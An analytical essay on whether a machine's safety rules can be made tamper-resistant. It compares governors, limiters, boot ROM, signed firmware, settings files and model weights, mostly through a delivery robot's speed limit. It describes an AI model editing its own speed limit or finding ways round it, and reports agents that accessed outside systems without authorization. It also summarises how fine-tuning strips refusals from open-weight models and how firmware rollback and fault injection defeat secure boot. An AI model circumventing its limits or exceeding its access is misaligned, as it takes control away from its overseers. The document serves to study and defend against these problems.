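# Hardcoding safety constraints in hardware versus software: can a machine's core rules be made tamper-resistant?

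## Hardware, firmware, software, and what it means to hardcode a rule

A safety constraint is a rule that limits what a machine can do, regardless of commands from its controlling program or operator. For example, a factory robot stops when someone opens the gate of its cage, and a kettle switches off when it boils dry. Engineers can put such a rule in a machine's hardware, firmware or software, and this choice largely determines who can change the rule afterwards. The US standards institute NIST defines hardware as the material physical components of a system, and software as programs and data that may change while they run. Firmware is code and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, so that they cannot change during execution. The definition doesn't rule out changes between runs, and most modern firmware can be replaced, usually only with code that its maker has signed.

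A hardcoded rule is fixed in a circuit, a mechanism or write-once memory, so that no program running on the machine can alter it. Programmers also use the word for a number typed directly into a program's source code, but this gives much weaker protection, because anyone who can replace the program can replace the number.

The case for hardcoding starts with how easily software can be changed. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the web essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for strict limits on the most powerful AI systems, points out that software, unlike hardware, spreads at almost no cost and can be modified instantly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to AI models, also looks to hardware because software restrictions may not be enough. In robotics, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that control physical bodies,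 lists tampering with firmware and motor commands alongside worn parts and overheating, because an attack and an accident can cause the same dangerous movement.

The best-known fictional example of hardcoded rules is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from the 1940s. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Asimov put the Laws in the structure of the robot's "positronic brain", where the circuitry physically prevents the robot from breaking them (Clarke, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, 1993). The stories get their plots from the vagueness of words such as "injure" and "human".

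### One speed limit in six places

A sidewalk robot that delivers meals is a simpler example. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County in Florida was considering limiting such robots to 8 mph on sidewalks and 6 mph in busy pedestrian areas, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026). A manufacturer that wants its robot to keep to 8 mph could put the limit in at least six places.

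A mechanical governor is the oldest of them. Small weights turn with the axle, and as it spins faster they swing outward against a spring until, past a certain speed, they press a brake against a drum. Holding a weight of mass *m* at distance *r* from the axle takes a force of *mrω²*, where *ω* is the rate of rotation, so the spring's stiffness sets the speed at which the brake engages. For a wheel with a radius of 10 cm, 8 mph is about 340 turns a minute. No program or network connection can change the governor, but a person with a spanner can raise the robot's top speed by fitting a stiffer spring. Fitting wheels a quarter larger also raises it, to 10 mph, because the governor limits only turns per minute.

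An electrical limiter does the same job with a circuit. A sensor on the wheel sends out pulses, the circuit converts the pulse rate into a voltage, and a comparator cuts the motor's power whenever that voltage rises above a reference value set by a resistor. Changing the limit requires access to the circuit board, a soldering iron and a different resistor. Software still cannot change it, unless the designers have wired the main processor to the reference voltage so that they can adjust it later.

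Boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and it is fixed in the silicon during manufacturing. If the number 8 were stored there, only the chip's designer could change it, and only in chips not yet made. But the number has no effect unless a circuit or program reads it and acts on it. The boot code can copy the limit into a register, a small store inside the motor-control circuit, and lock that register until the next restart, so that every later program runs under a limit it can read but not change. If the ordinary driving program reads and applies the number instead, anyone who replaces that program removes the rule, even though the silicon is unchanged.

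Signed firmware keeps the limit in rewritable memory, but the robot accepts a new version only if the maker has signed it. The signature is based on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits. Changing a single digit of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or company. The maker uses a secret private key to turn the new firmware's hash into a signature, and every robot stores the matching public key, which it uses to check that the signature fits the file. The robot needs no secret for this check, and someone who reads out the public key gains nothing by it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the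 speed limit in it is sensible.

Anyone who can use the maker's private key can therefore change the rule. That is normally only the maker, but it could also be someone who has stolen the key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how to build rules into AI chips, describe two protections that devices may have. In secure boot, each stage of the start-up sequence checks the signature of the next before running it, which blocks firmware that the maker never signed. Rollback protection blocks old firmware that the maker did sign, by comparing its version number with one held in secure memory. Suppose the robot's maker shipped version 1 with a limit of 12 mph and version 2 with a limit of 8 mph. The signature on version 1 would still be valid, so without rollback protection an owner could reinstall it to get the higher limit back.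 Petrie and Aarne add that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attack, since a well-timed disturbance of the power supply can make an unprotected chip accept an invalid signature.

In an ordinary program, the limit may be one line in a settings file. Anyone with an administrator's password can edit it, as can an intruder who has gained the same rights, and a faulty update can overwrite it. The change takes only a keyboard to make and can reach a whole fleet of machines within minutes.

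The last place is the AI model that steers the robot. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model trained on examples of slow driving will usually drive slowly. No line in the model contains the speed limit, so no one can look it up or lock it. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can weaken the habit through further training. Changing the weights may not be necessary. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that when safety rests only on the model, people may get around it through adversarial prompting (inputs designed to make the model misbehave) or by compromising the software around it. The same paper calls it an open question whether safety can move from software into hardware.

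A rule gets easier to change remotely as it moves from a mechanical governor to model weights. This is a weakness only if nobody has a good reason to change the rule, and lawmakers often do. In June 2026 the city of Coral Gables, also in Miami-Dade County, set a sidewalk limit of 11 km/h (about 7 mph) and gave the operator Serve Robotics six months to adapt, as Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026) reported. A fleet with signed firmware could meet a new limit with one update. Robots with mechanical governors set too high would each have to go back to the workshop. Limits also differ by place. Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits* allows 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 20 mph on the shoulder of a highway, and lets local authorities lower the pedestrian limit to as little as 7 mph. Japan's limit on pedestrian paths is 6 km/h,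 according to the economy ministry (METI) page *Make Delivery Smart with Automated Delivery Robots*, so a robot built to Arizona's pedestrian limit could travel at more than three times the legal speed there.

Some legislators have tried to regulate how robots are built as well as how they behave. A bill before the Wisconsin Legislature (2017) defined a delivery robot as a device "capable of a maximum speed" of 10 mph or less, a requirement that a mechanical governor can meet. Pennsylvania's definition, as summarised by Ott and Maultsby in *iRobot*, is harder to meet because it covers a device "not capable" of exceeding 12 mph in a pedestrian area or 25 mph on the shoulder of a road. To switch between those limits, the robot needs some way to tell where it is, which a mechanical governor cannot provide.

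Rules for AI chips can be put in a similar range of places. Petrie and Aarne compare changes to software, changes to firmware, separate hardware fitted to existing chips, and hardware designed into the chip or its circuit board. They find that software and firmware are the fastest to deploy but depend on the limited protection the devices already have, while integrated hardware gives the best security but takes the longest. The rules listed in Keep the Future Human include a speed limit, which caps how fast a chip may run an AI model.

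### What the checks rest on

The boot ROM checks the firmware's signature, and the firmware may then check the driving program, but nothing inside the robot checks the boot ROM. Engineers call the component at the bottom of this chain the root of trust. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian information security glossary, draws on the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 and gives the reason: the component has to behave as expected every time, because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. "Trusted" here means that everything else depends on the component, not that anyone has shown it to be dependable.

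Something called "hardware" can also contain code. NIST's *Hardware root of trust* defines that term as a trusted combination of hardware and firmware, so a product sold on its hardware security may well contain a program, along with any bugs in it. By the strict definition of hardcoding, the robot's governor, fixed electrical limiter and boot ROM are hardcoded, but replaceable firmware is not, even if it is securely signed.

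A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a common example of security hardware in computers. The security vendor Teleport describes it as a microcontroller on the motherboard, which is to say a small separate computer beside the main processor. It stores cryptographic keys and keeps a record of what the machine has started. Before each piece of start-up code runs, the code already running sends the TPM a hash of it, and the TPM combines that hash with its existing record:

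*new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of code)*

Later software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, and only a restart clears it. The TPM can then sign the record for an outsider to inspect (attestation), or release a key only if the record matches an expected value. The TPM does not control the motor, so a robot with a tampered speed limit would still go too fast, though its operator might be able to detect the tampering.

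### The argument in eight premises

People who want to hardcode a safety constraint usually give one reason, that software is easy to change. The full argument is longer.

1. Whoever controls the software can change a rule kept there. For the robot, this means the maker, the operator's administrators and any intruder with their rights.

2. The rule translates into terms that hardware can check. Turns per minute do. "Slow down near a school" does not, unless something supplies the robot's position and a map.

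3. Software cannot rewrite what the designers fixed in hardware. This holds for a spring. It fails for a "hardware" limit that sits in a register which the designers forgot to lock.

4. The machine cannot act except through the rule. An electrical limiter that cuts the motor's power governs the motor, and a robot rolling down a steep hill needs no motor to pass 8 mph.

5. Someone holding the machine cannot alter the rule or extract its secrets, or at least cannot do so unnoticed. The person most likely to try may be the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes this point about AI chips, where the users themselves could be the attackers, and concludes that protection against tampering may have to be unusually reliable.

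6. Nobody can swap the part that holds the rule. A limiter on a plug-in board invites replacement by a board without one, and Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker could more easily detach hardware added to an AI chip after manufacture than hardware built into it.

7. The part delivered is the part designed. Petrie and Aarne consider an attack on the supply chain in which someone diverts a fraction of the chips before the factory adds the component that enforces the rule. Those chips would need no tampering later.

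8. Whoever may change the rule will not misuse that power. Petrie and Aarne would have the hardware accept an update only after a sufficient number of parties, named in advance, had approved it. A rule that nobody can change avoids the problem of misused updates, at the price that nobody can lower the limit when the county does.

The conclusion that the rule will hold in hardware where it would not have held in software needs all eight premises. Premise 1 gives the reason for moving the rule out of software. Each of the others excludes one way of getting around the rule, and a single remaining way is enough to defeat it. Even the best governor is useless if the robot's owner has bought a wheel hub without one. If, for illustration, premises 2 to 8 each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of one another, all seven would be true together only about 48 per cent of the time.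 Real premises are seldom independent, since a person who can open the casing to alter a part can often replace it too.

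## Whom the rule has to hold against

Premise 1, that whoever controls the software can change a rule kept there, is true almost by definition. It is harder to know who controls the software or could take control of it. The term "tamper-resistant" also leaves the attacker unspecified, and a lock that keeps out a child may not delay a locksmith. A buyer can learn little from the term without what security engineers call a threat model, a description of whom the device should stop and what time, tools and passwords that person has.

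Five adversaries matter for safety constraints, and the delivery robot's 8 mph limit shows how they differ. The limit can be set in software, by the line in a settings file, or in hardware, by the electrical limiter with its fixed resistor.

### One speed limit, five adversaries

The rule has to hold first against the robot's own software. An ordinary bug could break it, such as a route planner that requests 12 mph. A harder case is an AI model that works against the rule, perhaps because its training rewarded fast deliveries. If the model can edit the settings file, the software limit fails. If the operating system blocks the edit, the limit holds until the model finds a way around that block. The resistor holds in both cases, although the model could still exceed 8 mph by choosing steep streets.

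The AI itself is no longer a hypothetical adversary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside systems without authorization. Some proposals, such as the Governable AI framework, assume that the AI may attack the rule.

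A remote intruder who steals an administrator's password can raise the robot's software limit but cannot change the resistor, because that requires physical access to the robot.

The owner has the robot on a bench, with tools, privacy and plenty of time. Editing the settings file takes a minute, while replacing the resistor takes perhaps an hour and a part worth a few cents, so the hardware limit is only slightly harder to defeat. Signed firmware might well be harder to defeat than the resistor, because getting past the signature check may require fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it makes an error). A hardware limit has a clear advantage against somebody who has only a network connection, but whether it has one against somebody with a soldering iron depends on the hardware.

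The maker signs the robot's updates, so it can raise the software limit after the sale without telling anyone. It could also fit the wrong resistor at the factory, and a supplier could deliver comparators that trip at the wrong voltage. The hardware limit therefore does not protect against a maker that cheats from the beginning, but it does protect against one that changes its mind later, because changing the resistor would mean recalling the robots.

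The last adversary is the authority that sets the rule. A county could misuse its power to favor one company by ordering a competitor to slow its robots to 1 mph. The competitor could carry out that order overnight if the limit were set in software, but fixed resistors would make it impractical.

### Adversaries who must not be caught

In the threat-model appendix to their study of AI chips, Petrie and Aarne also distinguish adversaries by whether they mind being caught. A covert adversary breaks the rule only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary breaks it openly. A delivery company that would lose its permit if caught is covert, and someone who buys a used robot to race it on private land is overt.

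Petrie and Aarne assume that a company breaking domestic regulations would do so covertly. It would tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and would prefer a firmware flaw that it could pass off as an accident. If inspections were random, it would alter only a few chips, which it could report as lost. Secret schemes can still involve many people. Petrie and Aarne note that in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and it might have weakened the chips in advance if it had helped design them. A state breaking the treaty openly could assign thousands of experts.

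A little arithmetic shows what random inspections achieve. If a company has altered a fraction *f* of a large fleet and an inspector opens *n* robots chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered robot is roughly

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

With 60 inspections, the chance of finding at least one altered robot is about 95 per cent if the company has altered one in twenty, but only about 26 per cent if it has altered one in two hundred. Inspections therefore limit how much a covert adversary can cheat, even when they don't prevent all cheating. That may be enough for a rule about training large AI models, because such training takes many chips. It is not enough to protect a secret, because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an attacker may need to break into only one device to steal it. Inspections achieve little against an overt adversary, so the device has to protect itself, for example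 by disabling itself when somebody opens it.

The other major difference is whether an attack has to be repeated by hand. The total cost of altering *N* machines is

*D + N × c*

where *D* is the cost of working out the attack and *c* is the cost of applying it to one machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw in the robot's firmware costs $100,000 to find and nothing to exploit on each robot, while a change to the circuit board costs $1,000 to work out and $200 per robot. For a single robot, the circuit board is far cheaper to attack. Beyond about 500 robots the firmware flaw is cheaper, and for 10,000 robots it still costs $100,000, against about $2 million for the circuit boards. If the person who found the flaw publishes a program that exploits it, everyone else gets the attack for free. The circuit board still costs everyone $200 and an hour at a bench. This is why a hardware rule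 that any competent technician can defeat may still do more to restrain a whole fleet than a software rule that only a handful of experts can break.

### Safeguards that users can train away

Developers train open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Researchers have tested this kind of software rule especially severely. The adversary is much like an owner tampering with a machine at a workbench, but works on a rented computer and can copy the altered model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a single modified version can reach many users. They also note that retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

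Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

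Removing the safeguards takes little further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences tend to report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent testers have found that even the best methods fail after several hundred steps. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights after processing a batch of examples.) Casper and colleagues add that even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

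Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest comparisons, *TamperBench*, with 21 models and nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general ability, because an attacker has little use for a ruined model that agrees to everything. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

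Five of those models already had special defences against tampering. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one. In a separate experiment, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 steps and only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful, but the score stayed at 0.82 or above against a full-strength attack. A developer could therefore truthfully call the same model tamper-resistant or not, depending on which attacker they had in mind. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights), though early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

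A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-relevant biology documents out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When tested on related but harmless biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Bengio and colleagues call careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model at present.

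However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it with the question, as a web search might. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective. They say current evidence suggests that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing a harmful request. A speed limit looks more like one of these tendencies, because a robot can hardly learn to drive without learning how to go faster.

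In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question even the biology result. A model's weights can be rewritten without changing its outputs, and doing so affects how fast further training changes the model. They trained O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models for 293 steps on biology questions. The filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on these training questions with its original weights and 69.3 per cent with rewritten weights, practically the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. They conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance.

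That goes further than the evidence, which comes from a short attack with three runs per setting. The rewritten model still scored lower than the unfiltered one on questions held back from training (54 per cent against 60), though results varied widely between runs. But the rewriting takes few resources, and tests that leave it out may make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Where software is enough

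Trained refusals are a weak form of software rule. A speed limit in ordinary code takes only a few lines with an exact meaning, which makes it possible to prove things about them. In formal verification, engineers write down what a program must do and construct a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that it always does so. If the robot's limiter receives a requested speed *r* and passes on a speed *f(r)*, the property to prove is

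*0 ≤ f(r) ≤ 8 for every possible r*

Even a million tests would cover only some of the possible requests, while the proof covers all of them, including malformed ones an intruder might send. But the limiter also needs protection from the other programs on the robot, so engineers need a second, much harder proof that the operating system never lets those programs write to the limiter's memory.

Formally verified code withstood expert attack on real systems in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *flexHEG*, a talk about secure hardware for AI, Davidad credits the programme with showing between 2013 and 2017 that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. He argues that when attacker and defender are both as capable as possible, "the defender just wins". This is a little too strong, since a proof shows only that the code does what its specification requires,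 and only if the processor works as assumed. Davidad also accepts that much labour remains, such as verifying the software that operates Nvidia's chips, though he expects AI to reduce it. He is less certain that engineers can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack, which counts against treating hardware as the safe choice by default.

Premise 1 is therefore weaker than it looks for the first two adversaries, the AI model and the remote intruder. Either may run programs on the robot without being able to alter a verified limiter, as long as nobody gives them the right to install a new one. Verification does not stop an owner with physical access to the robot, who can try to replace the verified program.

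Most machines never face a laboratory attacker, because nobody would gain enough from the attack. Petrie and Aarne apply the same standard to AI chips, where they consider protection sufficient if most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain. An operator that raised its robots' speed limit from 8 to 10 mph would save a few minutes per delivery but risk losing its permit, since an official with a speed gun could catch the violation from across the street. Breaking a rule about what an AI chip computes could be worth far more and would not be visible to a passer-by.

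## Which rules a circuit can check

Premise 2 of the argument for hardcoding is that a safety constraint translates into terms an instrument can measure. A speed limit does, since an official with a speed gun can catch a robot doing 10 mph. Many of the rules people most want a machine to keep, including Asimov's First Law, do not translate easily.

A circuit works with voltages and counts. Like the robot's electrical limiter, it can compare a sensor's reading with a fixed value, and it can combine several such comparisons ("too fast, and the gate is open") before it switches something on or off. It can also measure time by counting clock ticks. A small resistor in the supply line produces a voltage proportional to the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives power. An electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, so a circuit that caps the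 current also caps how hard a robot can push.

A circuit has to respond the same way to any two situations that produce identical sensor readings. It can therefore check a rule only if the readings always differ between situations the rule allows and situations it forbids. "Stay under 8 mph" meets this condition, but "do not harm anyone" does not.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a paper on why AI systems with physical bodies fail, describes a similar division. Kinematic safety means keeping the positions, velocities and accelerations of a robot's joints within limits, while task safety means avoiding harm to people and property and following the job's protocols. The paper's main warning is that a decision can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous. For example, a kitchen robot may understand which pan of boiling water its owner wants but swing it round too fast.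 Limits on measurable quantities can catch that kind of mistake.

### What a speed cap does for a pedestrian

Take a delivery robot that weighs 60 kg. Its energy of motion is *½mv²*, so at 1.5 m/s it carries

*½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 joules*

which is about what it would have after falling 11 cm. At 3 m/s it carries 270 joules, equivalent to a fall of 46 cm. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, so a speed cap limits what the robot can bring to a collision, as long as something also limits its weight. With 20 kg of groceries on board, the robot carries 90 joules at 1.5 m/s. To stay at 67.5 joules, the designer would have to lower the cap to 1.3 m/s.

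Energy is only a rough guide to injury. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy. At 3.1 m/s (6.9 mph), they estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 50 per cent for the chest, 20 per cent for the neck and 14 per cent for the head. The adult had a 33 per cent risk of a broken shin. Both also risked severe head injuries from hitting the ground afterwards. Miami-Dade County was considering a limit of 8 mph, so a robot could obey that limit and still pose these risks to a child.

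The risks fell below 5 per cent when the robot's speed relative to the pedestrian was under 1.5 m/s at impact. A wheel sensor measures only the robot's speed over the ground. If a child runs at 2 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the impact speed is 3.5 m/s. Capping the robot's speed is still worthwhile because it limits how much the robot adds to the impact speed.

Suppose the robot pushes a pedestrian sideways at 1.5 m/s. This harms her if it puts her in front of a van, but may save her life if it moves her out of the van's way. The speed, force and duration can be the same in both cases. A camera and an AI model might tell a shove from a rescue, but the rule would then depend on a model that may be no more reliable than the one the rule is supposed to restrain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications on a scale where level 0 is no specification and level 1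 relies on the intuitions of human judges. It puts rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system at level 2.

### Errors in both directions

A measurable rule that stands in for a rule about meaning is a proxy, and it can both allow harm and block useful acts. A speed limit, for example, doesn't stop a robot from parking across a fire exit or delivering the wrong patient's medicine at walking pace. But a limit of 1.5 m/s would slow a robot carrying a defibrillator to somebody whose heart has stopped. A 500-metre trip would take 5 minutes 33 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 47 seconds at 3 m/s.

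Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Measuring a different quantity can reduce both. For example, a 16-amp household circuit breaker cuts the power before an overloaded cable catches fire, but it doesn't reliably protect people from shocks, because less than 0.1 amps through the chest can kill. A residual-current device compares the current flowing out with the current coming back, and typically cuts the power when they differ by 0.03 amps, because the missing current may be passing through a person. It prevents many deaths without detecting people. But it does not trip if somebody touches both wires at once, since the two currents remain equal, and a damp appliance can trip it when nobody is being shocked, which can spoil the food in a freezer if nobody is home to restore the power.

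Finding a good proxy is easier in a narrow setting. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) gives an example in which "do no harm" forbids an aircraft on the ground to move ten metres to the left. A circuit could enforce that, because somebody has already worked out what harm means in that place at that moment. The same paper notes that the general principle gives no clear guidance when every available action harms someone. Towards Guaranteed Safe AI also ties the specification to the application. For an automated drug laboratory, it suggests a limit on how dangerous the identified molecules may be, although that is a much harder thing to measure than speed. (Proposals for AI chips often count computation as a proxy for risk.)

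A general definition of harm would be more useful, but philosophers have not agreed on one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls the attempts so far "a mess", and notes that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. Part of the difficulty is that harm depends on what would otherwise have happened. Chemotherapy makes a patient ill, but whether it harms her depends on how she would have fared without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that algorithms cannot reliably avoid harmful actions unless they reason about these alternatives as well as actual outcomes. A sensor can measure only what happened, so any estimate of the alternative has to come from a model of the world, which may be wrong.

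### Young's argument for physical limits

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, treats these difficulties as a reason to rely more on hardware. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) argues that an AI system cannot feasibly check in every case that it has understood its rules, and that no set of rules can capture harm completely. It concludes that designers should also put physical bounds on what a machine can do, such as limits on speed, force and reach that do not depend on its software. Young presents this approach as a complement to work on software, and as a research programme still under way.

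The claim about checking rests on Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), which proves that a simple version of the task is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Young turns each variable into a word with two meanings, and each condition into a constraint on which meanings fit together. A fast general method for finding consistent meanings would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

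Young illustrates the task with an AI system that has to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy:

- "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

A machine that does what users ask must record conversations, because good answers need the history. A machine that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what they asked for. Three words with two meanings each give 2³ = 8 combinations, and five satisfy both constraints. With *n* words there are *2ⁿ* combinations, which for 300 words is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

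The proof is sound, but it concerns the worst case. Young's own example is easy because each constraint links only two words, and computer scientists have long known fast methods for such problems, however many words there are. Programs for solving 3-SAT can also handle many practical problems with thousands of variables. Young accepts that the structure of the rules matters and suggests writing them so that each conclusion follows from the last, which avoids the search.

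Young answers the objection that typical cases may be easy by arguing that safety depends on the worst case, because an attacker will look for it. This is a fair point when an attacker can supply new constraints, for instance in a long and convoluted prompt. It is weaker when the designers have fixed the words and constraints in advance, because they can spend a month on the check before selling the machine. A machine can also refuse to act when a check takes too long. But a consistent reading is not necessarily the intended one, as the five surviving combinations show, and Young conjectures that ruling out rival readings is even harder.

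The claim that rules about harm are always incomplete uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether an act is harmful, and *S* the answer that the specification gives. The entropy *H(O)* measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I(O; S)* measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that for any external concept with some ambiguity or dependence on context, which the paper writes as *H(O) > 0*,

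*I(O; S) < H(O)*

so that some uncertainty always remains. Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) puts the conclusion more strongly, and calls complete specification "fundamentally impossible" wherever harm is defined outside the system's specifications.

The inequality does not follow from the reason Young gives, which is the data-processing inequality together with the fact that harm is external. If a specification is derived from some data *D* about the world, the data-processing inequality states that

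*I(O; S) ≤ I(O; D)*

Processing data cannot add information about the truth, but it need not lose any. The standard definition of mutual information, which *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe robot navigation, states for continuous quantities, shows what the gap consists of:

*I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)*

The last term is the uncertainty left after consulting the specification, and it can be zero. Suppose *O* is whether the robot is exceeding 8 mph, which it does half the time, so *H(O)* is 1 bit. The robot's actual speed is external to the rule, but an exact speedometer removes that entire bit of uncertainty and leaves no gap. A strict gap for harm requires assuming that no specification settles every case, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

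The assumption may well be true. Young points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort. But the amount of missing information is a poor measure of danger. Young proposes scoring a system's alignment by the ratio *I(O; S)/H(O)*. A specification that labelled every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful would get a perfect score of 1, because reversing its labels would recover the correct ones. A specification that forbade everything would score 0, even though it would prevent a robot that followed it from hitting anyone.

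Two later papers derive similar limits and state their assumptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about people's true preferences an AI system's objective must contain to be safe. One assumption is that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing how bad one outcome is doesn't help predict how bad another is. Physical injuries don't fit this assumption, because being hit at 4 m/s is predictably worse than being hit at 3 m/s. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any automatic checker that never approves a violation has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify compliant behaviour. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the behaviour. Withholding approval from compliant behaviour makes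 a system less useful but not less safe. The paper recommends evidence about particular cases instead of one checker for everything.

Young's practical advice holds even though the theorems are weak, because a designer who merely suspects that the rules about harm have gaps already has a reason to cap the robot's speed. But the cap helps only with harm that depends on speed, and similar limits exist for only some other dangers. A forum post, *open questions in physical ai safety*, complains that current work "guards the wrong layer" because it stops robots from bumping into people but leaves the AI model's decisions unguarded. The crash tests cast doubt on the post's claim that bumping is a solved problem, but the post is right that no limit on force will stop a robot from handing over the wrong medicine. Young leaves open whether physical limits could also make the software's task easier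 by reducing the number of situations it has to judge.

### When the sensor is wrong

Young compares hardware limits to a circuit breaker, which responds to current and cannot be "convinced" or "tricked". Many breakers need no separate sensor, because the dangerous current itself heats a metal strip until the strip bends and opens the switch. Most hardware limits do depend on a separate sensor, and even a perfect circuit will act on a false reading.

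Suppose the delivery robot's speed sensor counts the slots of a disc that turns with the wheel. If somebody replaces a 20-slot disc with a 10-slot one, the limiter receives half as many pulses and does not cut the power until 16 mph, even though every part of the limiter is intact. If the sensor's wire breaks, the limiter receives no pulses, just as when the robot is standing still. The designer can have the circuit cut the power whenever the motor draws current but no pulses arrive. This check would not help on ice, where a robot can slide downhill with its wheels locked and a measured speed of zero.

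More complex rules need more sensors, and each sensor adds another way for the check to fail. A speed limit that varies by location might depend on a satellite receiver, which calculates the robot's position from faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. Signing a sensor's messages stops an intruder from forging them on the way to the limiter, but it doesn't stop the intruder from manipulating what the sensor measures. For example, a thermometer in a bag of ice will send a correctly signed reading of 0 °C even if the machine it is meant to monitor is hot.

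*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a separate controller between an AI system and the machine it operates. In a self-driving car, for example, the cameras, radar and satellite receiver connect to the controller, which checks each of the AI's commands against signed rules before passing it to the steering or brakes. The AI has no direct access to the sensors, so it cannot simply overwrite their readings. However, Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks, which seems to rule out considering a person who tampers with the radar. They also assume that people can write adequate rules. An interpreter in the controller turns rules written in nearly ordinary language into formal ones, so if it mistranslated a rule, the controller would enforce the wrong rule despite a valid signature.

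### A whole model fixed in silicon

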